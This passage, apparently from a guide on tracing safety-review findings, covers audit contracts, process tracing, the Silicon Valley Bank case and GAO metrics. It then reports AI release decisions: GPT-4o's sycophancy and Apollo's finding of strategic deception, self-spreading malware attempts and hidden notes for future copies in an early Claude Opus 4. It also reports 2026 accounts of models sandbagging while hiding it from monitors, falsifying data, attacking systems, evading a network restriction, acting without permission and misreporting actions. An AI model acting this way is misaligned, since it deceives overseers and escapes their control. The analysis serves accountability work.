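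The protection from lawsuits is the part of Fathom's proposal that most needs defending. Liability is one of two forces meant to keep paid reviewers honest, and the proposal weakens it for the developer just when a lenient certificate becomes more valuable. Scholl notes that an earlier version of the idea, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, would have let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties. Fathom's version leaves the verifier with the power to refuse a certificate, but refusing one means losing a customer.

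### The contract clauses to read first

An assessor who can see the agreement between an organisation and its reviewer should start with the clauses that would matter if the reviewer found something serious. If the agreement is confidential, the reviewer's report may state the main terms. If both sides refuse to describe them, the refusal is worth recording.

- Termination and renewal. The assessor should look for who can end the work early, on what grounds, and whether the reviewer is still paid. Short contracts need particular attention. A company that dislikes the results of a four-month pilot doesn't have to dismiss anybody, because it can simply not arrange another.
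- Publication. A right to approve the report is a veto. A right to redact is weaker, but its strength depends on the permitted grounds, the deadline and whether the reviewer can say what is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states near the top that, except where the report notes otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions.
- Withheld information. Words such as "technical infeasibility" can cover almost anything if the organisation under review decides what they mean. It helps if the reviewer can list every refused request.
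- Conversations with staff. The clause should say whether the reviewer can approach people without going through management, whether a manager may sit in, and what protects an employee who volunteers something damaging.
- Selection and replacement of the team. A company that can reject individual reviewers may be able to remove the one person who understands the hazard.
- Payment and other business. The fee may be small beside what the reviewer's parent company earns from the same client, so the assessor needs both figures.
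- Delivery of the report. If it goes only to the managers whose project is under review, they control whether the decision owner ever sees it.

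## Following each finding to the decision it should affect

A reviewer can have full access, secure funding and the right to publish, and still write a report that nobody acts on. To find out what a report changed, an assessor can trace each finding from when the reviewer first wrote it down to the system as it runs today. This takes longer than reading a list of closed actions, but most of it needs no technical skill.

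A timeline is the easiest place to start. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) recommends one to political scientists who want to explain a single event, and the same method works for a launch. The assessor lists findings, decisions and system changes by date, and notes which document supports each entry.

### From the reviewer's notes to the machine

The assessor first lists every finding, with its date and the severity the reviewer originally gave it. Drafts, reviewers' notes and covering emails are better sources for this list than the final report, because people may have softened or dropped findings before it came out. If a draft says that a pump's low-battery alarm fails, but the final report says that the alarm "may benefit from further verification", the assessor should find out who asked for the change and what evidence they offered. Reviewers make mistakes, and the engineers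 they criticise are often the first to notice, so a dropped finding isn't suspicious if somebody recorded why it was wrong. If the organisation won't release the drafts, the reviewers may still be able to say whether the final report leaves out anything they considered serious.

The assessor should next establish what the decision owner knew, and when. A distribution list shows only who could have read the report. A question the owner asked about the finding, or a slide the owner saw, is much better evidence. The assessor should copy the slide's exact wording, because a summary may omit the doubts in an engineer's analysis, as happened before Columbia's re-entry.

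The assessor then records what the organisation did. Eight responses cover most cases.

| Response | What it might mean for the pump | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | The company cancels the launch | Whether any pumps left the warehouse, perhaps under another name |
| Delayed | The pumps ship three weeks late | Whether anyone worked on the fault in that time |
| Restricted | Only intensive care wards may use the pump | Where the delivered pumps are |
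| Repaired | Engineers rewrite the alarm software | Whether the alarm sounds on pumps taken from stock |
| Monitored | Hospitals report silent alarms to the company | How many reports would trigger a recall, and who reads them |
| Document amended | The manual tells nurses to check the battery hourly | Whether nurses have the new page and follow it |
| Risk accepted | The director signs a statement that the fault is tolerable | Whether the director saw the finding as the reviewers wrote it |
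| Nothing | The company has no record of a response | Whether somebody fixed the fault without recording it |

One finding can get several of these responses, and the milder ones aren't necessarily evasions. A director who studies a finding, weighs it against the harm of withholding the pump and accepts the risk has taken the finding into account. The review was substantive if a worse finding would have led to a different decision. Monitoring is hard to tell from doing nothing unless someone has set the point at which the company will act.

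Corrective actions that amend documents need the closest look. A missing instruction can kill a patient, so adding a page to the manual is sometimes the right remedy. But it is also one of the easiest responses, and it doesn't fix an alarm that failed to sound. *Audit masquerade* (2024), a study of corrective actions by Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, argues that audits can provide comfort without treating serious safety problems. An assessor can go through the actions from a single report in an afternoon, asking what each would physically change, or what somebody would do differently at work, once it was complete.

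The last step is to check the system itself. To find out whether a closed fault is gone, the assessor needs to take a few pumps from stock, run their batteries down under the conditions in the original finding, and listen. The assessor should choose the pumps and confirm that hospitals have the same software version. The assessor can count hazards still marked open, like the Nimrod's, from the file, but can find one closed by mistake only by testing the equipment. If there isn't time to check every finding, the assessor should check the most severe first, then a random few of the others.

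### Whether the finding caused the response

A launch can slip after a critical finding for reasons unrelated to it. Suppose a company plans to ship 500 infusion pumps on 3 March. On 20 February its reviewers report that the low-battery alarm sometimes stays silent. The pumps ship on 24 March with new alarm software, and the company credits the review. A sceptic replies that a supplier had delivered the tubing late and that the programmers had planned the new software anyway.

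Political scientists deal with this kind of dispute by process tracing, looking within one case for evidence that would favour one explanation over its rivals. Collier describes four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. If the finding delayed the launch, the director must have known about the alarm before postponing. An email postponing the launch on 18 February, two days before the reviewers reported, would rule out the company's explanation. An email dated 21 February would be consistent with that explanation but wouldn't confirm it, because late tubing could also have caused the postponement.

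A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the proposed explanation were false. Suppose the last of the tubing arrived on 19 February, and two days later the director wrote to the warehouse to hold the pumps until the alarm worked. The director would have had little reason to write that if the alarm had made no difference. If no such message exists, the company's explanation becomes only a little weaker, since the director may have given the order by telephone.

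Weaker clues, such as the director thanking the reviewers at a staff meeting, are called straws in the wind. A doubly decisive test would confirm one explanation and eliminate the others, but BetterEvaluation, a resource for people who evaluate programmes, warns that such evidence is rarely available. Collier suggests that investigators can sometimes get the same result by combining several weaker tests.

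A little probability shows why the hoop and the smoking gun behave so differently. Write *H* for the claim that the finding delayed the launch and *E* for a piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The table uses invented figures and starts from an even chance that the company is right.

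| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the review caused the delay | Chance if it did not | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The director knew about the alarm before postponing | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| The director ordered the warehouse to wait for the alarm | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

An assessor who finds both pieces of evidence shouldn't multiply their effects. A director who ordered the warehouse to wait for the alarm knew about it, so the message already provides most of the evidence the first test could add.

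The tests also depend on what the assessor assumes. If a reviewer mentioned the alarm to the director over lunch on 17 February, the email of 18 February no longer eliminates anything. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a suspect looks too timid to have struck a savage blow. An investigator who thinks timidity makes his guilt unlikely, rather than impossible, will keep him on the list. Collier therefore treats the categories as a guide, and in a 2019 addendum he recommends later work that replaces them with degrees of probability, as in the table.

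The addendum also points out that rival explanations can both be true. Suppose the last tubing arrived on 17 March and the new alarm software was ready on 24 March. Without the finding, the pumps would have shipped on 17 March, so the review accounts for one week of the three-week delay. The review may also account for the entire alarm repair, but that has to be tested separately. The programmers' version history would show whether they had begun the new software before 20 February.

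The side effects of a decision can also help show whether a finding influenced it. If the alarm held up the pumps, the sales staff probably had to write to the waiting hospitals to explain the delay, and perhaps agree a discount. Those letters had no part in the decision, and Collier would normally count them as straws in the wind. They are still worth finding, because the people who wrote them weren't trying to prove that the review worked.

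### Questions that prosecutors already ask

American prosecutors make similar judgements about companies that break the law. A company under investigation will usually say that it had a compliance programme, meaning the staff, rules and checks that are supposed to prevent crime. The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) helps prosecutors decide how much credit to give such a programme when they consider charges and penalties. Its three main questions are whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice.

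Several of the detailed questions fit a safety review with hardly any change:

- Have there been deals that the company "stopped, modified, or further scrutinized" because of compliance concerns? For a safety review, the deals become launches.
- How have management and the board followed up on audit findings?
- How does the company report the results of its tests and track the actions that follow?
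- How high up in the company do investigators' findings go?
- Had anyone had an earlier chance to detect the misconduct, such as an audit report on the control that later failed? Why did the company miss it?
- Has the company turned down requests for resources from its compliance staff, and on what grounds?

The guidance also suggests testing an internal hotline by tracking one report from start to finish, which applies the tracing procedure on a small scale.

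Asking about stopped deals is useful because the answer should be a list of names and dates. But a company that expects the question can keep a file of minor deals it called off while letting important ones through unchanged, so an assessor should also ask what was the largest launch the reviewers objected to and what happened to it. A company with no examples may have had nothing worth stopping.

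The Justice Department doesn't treat its questions as a checklist, and tells prosecutors that misconduct alone doesn't prove that a programme was ineffective. Its expectations have been fairly stable, and its 2026 policy still expects companies to analyse the root causes of misconduct and deal with them, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

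### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held large deposits from technology companies, many of them above the insured limit, and had invested much of the money in bonds. Rising interest rates cut the value of the bonds, depositors withdrew their money, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of the bank. In the covering letter, Vice Chair Michael Barr blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but added that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

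The review is unusually good material for tracing, because it gives the date of each open finding and of most of the supervisors' decisions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Supervisors rate the bank's liquidity, its ability to pay depositors on demand, as "Strong" |
| 2 November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on liquidity, two of them urgent |
| Autumn 2021 | Supervisors consider a lower rating for governance and postpone it |
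| 31 May 2022 | Three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| 17 August 2022 | The lower governance rating takes effect |
| 15 November 2022 | A finding on how the bank models interest-rate risk |
| 1 December 2022 | Staff warn senior officials about the bank's exposure in a recession |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank closes with all ten of these findings still open |

From 2019, supervisors issued 54 findings to the bank and its parent company, and 31 were still open when the bank failed. CCUL, a credit union trade body, citing the review, notes that 31 open findings was three times the average for similar banks. Twelve of the 31 had the more urgent grade, and 15 had been open for more than sixteen months.

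At least 13 of the open findings concerned computer systems, data or information security. Only one concerned interest-rate risk, and supervisors issued it less than four months before the failure. It dealt with the bank's simulations, which the bank could have improved without selling any bonds. Similarly, the 2021 examination behind the six liquidity findings looked at how the bank managed liquidity, not at its actual liquidity position. So even when supervisors addressed interest-rate and liquidity risk, they were largely examining procedures.

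Senior officials eventually got a clear account of the danger. The memorandum of 1 December 2022 went to senior supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and an official at the Board in Washington. It identified liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. Clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and the bonds had lost so much value that the bank would take heavy losses if it had to sell them to pay depositors.

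Supervisors were slow to act on their findings. They put off the lower rating in 2021 partly because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, which raised the standard of proof for a later warning. The lower rating, once issued, created a presumption that supervisors would negotiate a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement, with the bank. The memorandum was still in draft when the bank failed, partly because officials had waited to see whether forthcoming examinations would give them more to include. Supervisors had also told the bank in 2021 to expect an agreement about its information technology, but dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

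The Federal Reserve's review attributes some of this caution to pressure from the Fed's leadership to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. It bases this on interviews with staff, who had reason to explain the delay that way. No formal policy required the change, and the review says the effect of the pressure is hard to judge. The postponed rating and the unfinished agreement are firmer evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory.

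The bank might have failed even if it had dealt with all 31 findings. Better computer security would not have kept depositors from leaving, and an accurate simulation helps only if managers act on it. The Federal Reserve's main conclusions include that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and that they did not do enough to get the weaknesses they had identified fixed. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), one witness stressed the first failure. He compared the examinations to management consulting and said supervisors needed to focus on core financial risks more than they needed additional rules. The case is therefore strong evidence that serious findings can stay open for over a year with little consequence, but weaker evidence that closing them would have prevented the bank's failure.

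The supervisors' own reviewers missed the problem too. Federal Reserve Board staff assess each regional Reserve Bank's supervision every year, and from 2019 they rated San Francisco's programmes "Strong" or "Effective". In 2022 they praised the ability of the team assigned to Silicon Valley Bank. Board staff also took part in the supervision they were assessing, which the review describes as a potential conflict.

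### Accounting errors that clients leave uncorrected

Financial auditors keep better records of what becomes of their findings than most safety reviewers do. When auditors find an error in a company's accounts, they propose an adjustment. Managers either record the adjustment, which corrects the accounts, or waive it, which leaves the error in place. Waiving is often legitimate, because accounting rules allow companies to leave errors too small or unimportant to mislead an investor.

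*The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, uses a large sample of audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board had inspected to study how often managers recorded or waived proposed adjustments, and what followed. Regulators had worried that auditors and clients focus on whether an error exceeds a numerical threshold and ignore what kind of error it is. A safety committee can make the same mistake if it dismisses a fault because it is rare, without asking what happens when it occurs.

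*The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments* (2022) reports that waiving proposed adjustments was associated with more audit work, higher fees and more proposed adjustments in the next period. The researchers think auditors were responding to the extra risk. If so, a finding that changed nothing in one year's accounts still influenced the next year's audit. The larger number of later adjustments is harder to interpret, because the clients' accounts may have been worse or the auditors may have looked harder.

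Among clients with similar amounts of proposed adjustments, auditors were less likely to resign from those that had waived more, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Perhaps auditors let trusted clients waive more, or perhaps auditors who want to keep a client don't insist on the adjustments. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, and it can't show which explanation is right.

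Safety reviewers could copy the record-keeping. If a committee noted for each finding whether the company had corrected the problem and, if not, who agreed to leave it, an outsider could see in a few minutes which warnings had accumulated over several years.

### Why closure rates mislead

Organisations often summarise all this as the percentage of findings they have closed. A company with 18 findings about missing signatures and two about a lethal fault can close the 18 and report a rate of 90%. At Silicon Valley Bank, at most 23 of the 54 findings issued from 2019 (43%) had been closed by the time it failed. Closing ten more findings about its computing problems would have raised that figure to at most 61%, but left the bank just as vulnerable to rising interest rates.

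The wording of a finding also affects how easily a company can close it. The company only has to hold a meeting to close "Consider reviewing the alarm policy", but it needs working alarms to close "the alarm must sound within ten seconds on every pump". Reviewers who know that managers will judge them by the closure rate have a reason to write findings that are easy to close. A company can also close a finding before fixing the problem, for instance when engineers submit a repair plan. One of Silicon Valley Bank's urgent liquidity findings was about its project plan for improving liquidity management, so a better plan might have been enough to close it.

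Even careful organisations produce figures that are difficult to compare. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, publishes the percentage of its past recommendations that agencies have implemented. *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* explains that GAO lengthened the period for this measure from four years to five in fiscal year 2025 because agencies needed more time. The longer period may well give a fairer picture of slow reforms, but it can also raise the published rate without any change in how agencies behave. If agencies always implement 70% of recommendations within four years and another 5% in the fifth, the rate would rise from 70% to 75% in the year of the change.

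The choice of which recommendations to count matters even more. GAO has made more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010, and agencies have implemented about 84% of them. The Treasury implemented only four of its 34 priority recommendations, or 12%, in roughly a year, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025). At the Department of Education, Legis1 reports, one of eight priority recommendations was resolved between successive GAO letters. Agencies have had up to fifteen years to act on the cybersecurity recommendations, while the priority lists leave out those an agency has already implemented. Accurate figures can therefore be selected to support either praise or condemnation of the government's response to GAO.

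Findings can also leave a list without anyone acting on them. GAO removed two recommendations about pandemic emergency rental assistance from the Treasury's 34 priority recommendations because they no longer deserved priority. That seems reasonable for an emergency programme, but an assessor who sees a list get shorter should ask how many items were resolved and how many were withdrawn.

GAO requires more evidence when it claims a benefit from its work. Its staff must document a cause-and-effect link between the work and the benefit, and show that the agency or Congress has substantially completed the action. GAO counted $62.7 billion in financial benefits for fiscal year 2025 on this basis. The estimates generally come from sources outside GAO, but GAO itself judges whether its work caused the benefits.

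That judgement can be difficult. GAO says its work contributed to several provisions of a large budget law in 2025, including new limits on the taxes states use to help finance Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Congressional Budget Office expects those limits to save $191 billion over a decade, and savings of that size would have appealed to many legislators regardless of GAO's work. For a hoop test, an assessor could check whether GAO had raised the problem before Congress drafted the provision. It would be harder to find a smoking gun, such as a committee paper showing that the drafters added the limits only after reading GAO's analysis.

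An assessor who has only a closure rate can better estimate how many findings were fixed by rechecking a random sample of the closed ones. Suppose a company has closed 90% of its findings, and the assessor rechecks 20 of those and finds that six are still unfixed. The best estimate is then that the company has fixed 63% of all its findings, though with such a small sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 79%. The assessor should look at the six failures individually before considering the overall rate, since one of them may be a serious problem.

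## Findings before AI releases and what was done about them

AI developers rarely publish a list of findings that an outsider could sample and recheck. The nearest thing is usually a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes with the model. Developers sometimes also explain a decision afterwards, particularly if it went badly. Using these documents and press reports, an outsider can trace a few findings part of the way from a tester to a release.

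### The GPT-4o update that felt "slightly off"

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It ran automated tests, a trial with a small number of users, and sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model and judged its behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, describes the results.

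Automated tests of OpenAI's update to GPT-4o generally looked good, and trial users seemed to like the new version. Some staff testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but didn't name the problem. It was sycophancy, a tendency to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts or feeding their anger. OpenAI's staff had been discussing this risk in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it.

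OpenAI chose to rely on the figures over the testers' impressions. It began the rollout on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI thought a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed to the problem, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a more flattering model could have scored better. In the formula for a review's effect, the trial's chance *a* of flagging a faulty system may have been lower than its chance *b* of flagging a sound one. The testers' impressions were vague, but they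 didn't depend on user ratings.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over the testers. That mistake is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and it hasn't said how often testers had similar doubts about those. If they found something slightly off in most updates, the decision makers could have learned very little from one more such remark.

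Commercial motives could explain the launch, since a version that users like is good for business. OpenAI's own explanation is similar, as it says it launched because of trial users' reactions. Its account is fairly credible on the main point, because a company has little reason to invent testers whom it ignored. OpenAI withdrew the model only after the public had used it, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

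OpenAI then changed its launch process. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and false statements had mainly tracked progress. OpenAI promised to treat deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trial looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

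The account leaves out who made the decision, how many testers had doubts and what they wrote at the time. It also can't show that the new rule works, which an outsider could confirm only if OpenAI later held back a launch because of the model's behaviour.

### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic published much blunter advice from an outside tester, Apollo Research, which had advised it not to deploy an early version of its model Claude Opus 4 "either internally or externally". Apollo had found more strategic deception in this version than in any leading model it had studied before, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) quotes Apollo's notes, which describe the model trying to write self-spreading malware, fabricating legal documents and leaving hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo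 advised against deployment even though it didn't think this version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, but in a later version than the one the advice was about. In a passage that *Notes on Claude 4 system card* reproduces, Anthropic replied that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It attributed most of this behaviour to a serious fault in the early version, which was too ready to obey harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a developer or business gives a model). Anthropic had not yet dealt with this fault in the version that Apollo tested.

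Apollo's finding therefore appears to have been accurate, and Anthropic worked on the main cause before the launch. But if Anthropic's staff already knew about the fault, they might have fixed it without Apollo. An assessor could apply a hoop test by comparing the date of Apollo's report with the date engineers began the repair, but the quoted passage gives no date for either the advice or the reply. Outside confirmation might also have persuaded managers who doubted their own staff, and only internal messages from the time could show whether it did.

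The advice against internal use would be easier to check, because Anthropic's records should show whether its employees were using the early version when Apollo reported and whether they stopped.

One contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* complains that Anthropic did not bring Apollo back to test the final version. If that is right, Anthropic itself judged whether it had dealt with Apollo's finding. Companies routinely do this with ordinary audit findings, but a company's own judgment is weak evidence of a fix when the finding concerns deception. Apollo could have rerun the same scenarios on the final model.

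Anthropic also launched the model with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, as a precaution. Those mainly guard against people stealing the model or using it to help make weapons, so an assessor shouldn't count them as a response to Apollo's findings.

### GPT-6 Astra's restricted release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, is an internal policy that sets the precautions for models capable of causing severe harm. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

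On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from several days of internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

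Further tests removed most of the doubt. In one test supervised by OpenAI's experts, Astra built a working attack on a well-protected browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. On 1 September OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level. Two days later it released Astra but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided the safeguards were sufficient.

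The finding affected the terms of the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a customer's task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A company that wanted only a reassuring document would have little reason to inconvenience its customers this way.

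It is less clear that any finding could have stopped the release. On 10 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI announced that the safeguards were good enough, Axios reported that the company would eventually release Astra. The review may have settled only when and how to release it.

Outside testers' findings had less visible effect. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the task and took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The institute couldn't tell how much of this behavior was due to Astra suspecting it was in a simulation.

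Apollo had three days to test Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. At the highest effort setting, Astra's written reasoning included references to a possible test in about half of the samples. Because of this and the short test period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

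OpenAI published these reservations and still described Astra as its most aligned model. The critical essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* treats the outside results as strong evidence of misalignment, which goes further than either tester did. In the terms used for tracing findings, OpenAI seems to have accepted the risk. Outsiders can't tell whether its leaders had the outside results when they decided, because the card gives the length of Apollo's test but not its dates.

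OpenAI accepted another risk more openly. Its staff found that Astra could, when told to, deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge while hiding this from the company's monitors. They wrote that they would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. OpenAI justified the release partly by citing other tests in which Astra had respected restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests are also less informative if a model can recognise them. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, up from 2.8% for its predecessor. In the tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still drew about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. This supports OpenAI's case, but it can't rule out awareness that the model didn't write down.

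OpenAI promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond "a limit" without new evidence that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It gave no figure for that limit, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the next model had crossed it.

OpenAI had other reasons to publicise a slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic had just insisted it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI gave the August finding to a news outlet first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and publicising a Critical rating also advertises how powerful a model is. These motives could explain the publicity, but they explain the paused work less well, because the requirement for safeguards at this level was in OpenAI's framework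 before anyone had tested Astra.

### Changes that followed the intrusions

The July break-in at Hugging Face is a more serious rival explanation. A company whose models have just attacked someone else's systems will tighten its controls even if its reviews are worthless. A change is review-driven, rather than incident-driven, if it responds to a problem that reviewers reported before it did harm.

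| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-capable tools in research clusters | Incident |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls | Review |
| By 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Incident, perhaps also the review |
| 3 September | Released Astra with restricted cyber functions | Mainly the review |
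| By 25 September | Paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Incident |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Review, on OpenAI's account |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed its August slowdown to both the break-in and the Astra finding. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it attributed the training pause to the break-in alone. Its new monitoring rules help separate the two causes. The break-in could explain why OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's later decision to extend monitoring to every use of tools by Astra depended on the finding of 7 August.

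OpenAI had reviewed some of the same risks before July. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI had assessed Sol's cyber abilities as High, one level below Critical. That rating may have been correct, but it measured what the model could do to well-protected systems, not whether it would attack a bystander during a test.

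OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs, which it considered the most dangerous activities. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The company had therefore recognised the general danger of capable models with tools and network access, but had judged some of that activity safe enough to leave unmonitored.

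After the break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model struggling with a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding equipment instead. Without its normal safeguards, Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at the highest effort setting, and Astra in none. OpenAI deliberately chose the hardest tasks, so 55.4% isn't an estimate of ordinary behaviour. The result does suggest that a similar test before July could have given a warning, although such a test is much easier to design once you know what happened.

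The models involved in the break-in were running without the safeguards that OpenAI had on its public products at the time. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in, which may well be true. OpenAI would have learned little about this setup from a favourable review of the public product.

The September pause raises a similar question about the controls OpenAI introduced in August. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting its new security requirements in place. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

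The alert came within OpenAI's 30-minute target. For its most urgent alerts, OpenAI also expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that category, staff took far too long. The new monitoring worked, but the isolation failed. To judge the August review, an assessor would need to know whether anyone had approved this environment under the new requirements, and on what evidence.

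### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. It sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, and it did not always report its actions accurately.

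The decision is the clearest sign that the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o launch had some effect. In 2025 the company had used tests for deception mainly to track progress, but now it gave deception as a reason to hold back a model. GPT-6.1 was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, an advantage that might have outweighed the concerns, and Jain described a trade-off between safety and other qualities. This time, though, OpenAI had measured failures, which are harder to set aside than a feeling that something is off.

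Other explanations are possible. The general pause on training and tool use had begun a few days earlier, and it may have left OpenAI unable to fix the model or finish testing it by October. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 was not the model in the September incident, which removes the most direct link to that incident, but the summer's intrusions could have made OpenAI's leaders more cautious about any release. Sam Altman had also publicly supported slower development that month, so a launch would have been awkward.

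How much OpenAI gave up by shelving the model also matters. The essay *GPT-6 Astra* claims that GPT-6.1 already existed in early September and that OpenAI could train such a version largely within a week. If so, the company gave up much less than the label "next-generation" implies. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before and could keep selling it.

According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name. The reports don't give the dates of the tests or say who made the final decision, and they differ on whether OpenAI abandoned the model or only paused it. An assessor should therefore check whether a later release, perhaps under a different name, is based on the same model, and whether OpenAI repeated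 the two evaluations on it.

### Findings that outsiders rarely see

All of these cases are public largely because the developers disclosed them. Anthropic chose to publish Apollo's advice, and OpenAI chose to announce the Astra finding and discuss GPT-6.1 with a newspaper. GPT-4o is the only case here in which a developer clearly overruled a finding, and OpenAI disclosed it only after the launch had gone wrong and millions of people had seen the result. If the testers' doubts had concerned a fault that users didn't notice, OpenAI would have had little reason to mention them.

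Selective publication can mislead outsiders about how often a developer acts on safety findings. Suppose a developer receives 20 serious findings in a year, acts on 10 and overrules 10. It publishes nine of those it acted on and one of those it overruled. Outsiders see only these ten and conclude that the developer acts on 90% of serious findings, although the true figure is 50%.

Disclosure can also make a careful developer look worse than a secretive one. Readers could debate Anthropic's response to Apollo's advice because Anthropic had published that advice. At the time, Google and OpenAI were facing criticism over late or missing reports on their own recent models, as Fortune noted in 2025.

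Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a review that stops a release also removes the usual occasion for publishing the evidence. Outsiders have a long card on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released, but only a few quotations about the shelved GPT-6.1.

### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders could trace findings much more reliably if developers published a short decision record for every planned release, including those they cancelled.

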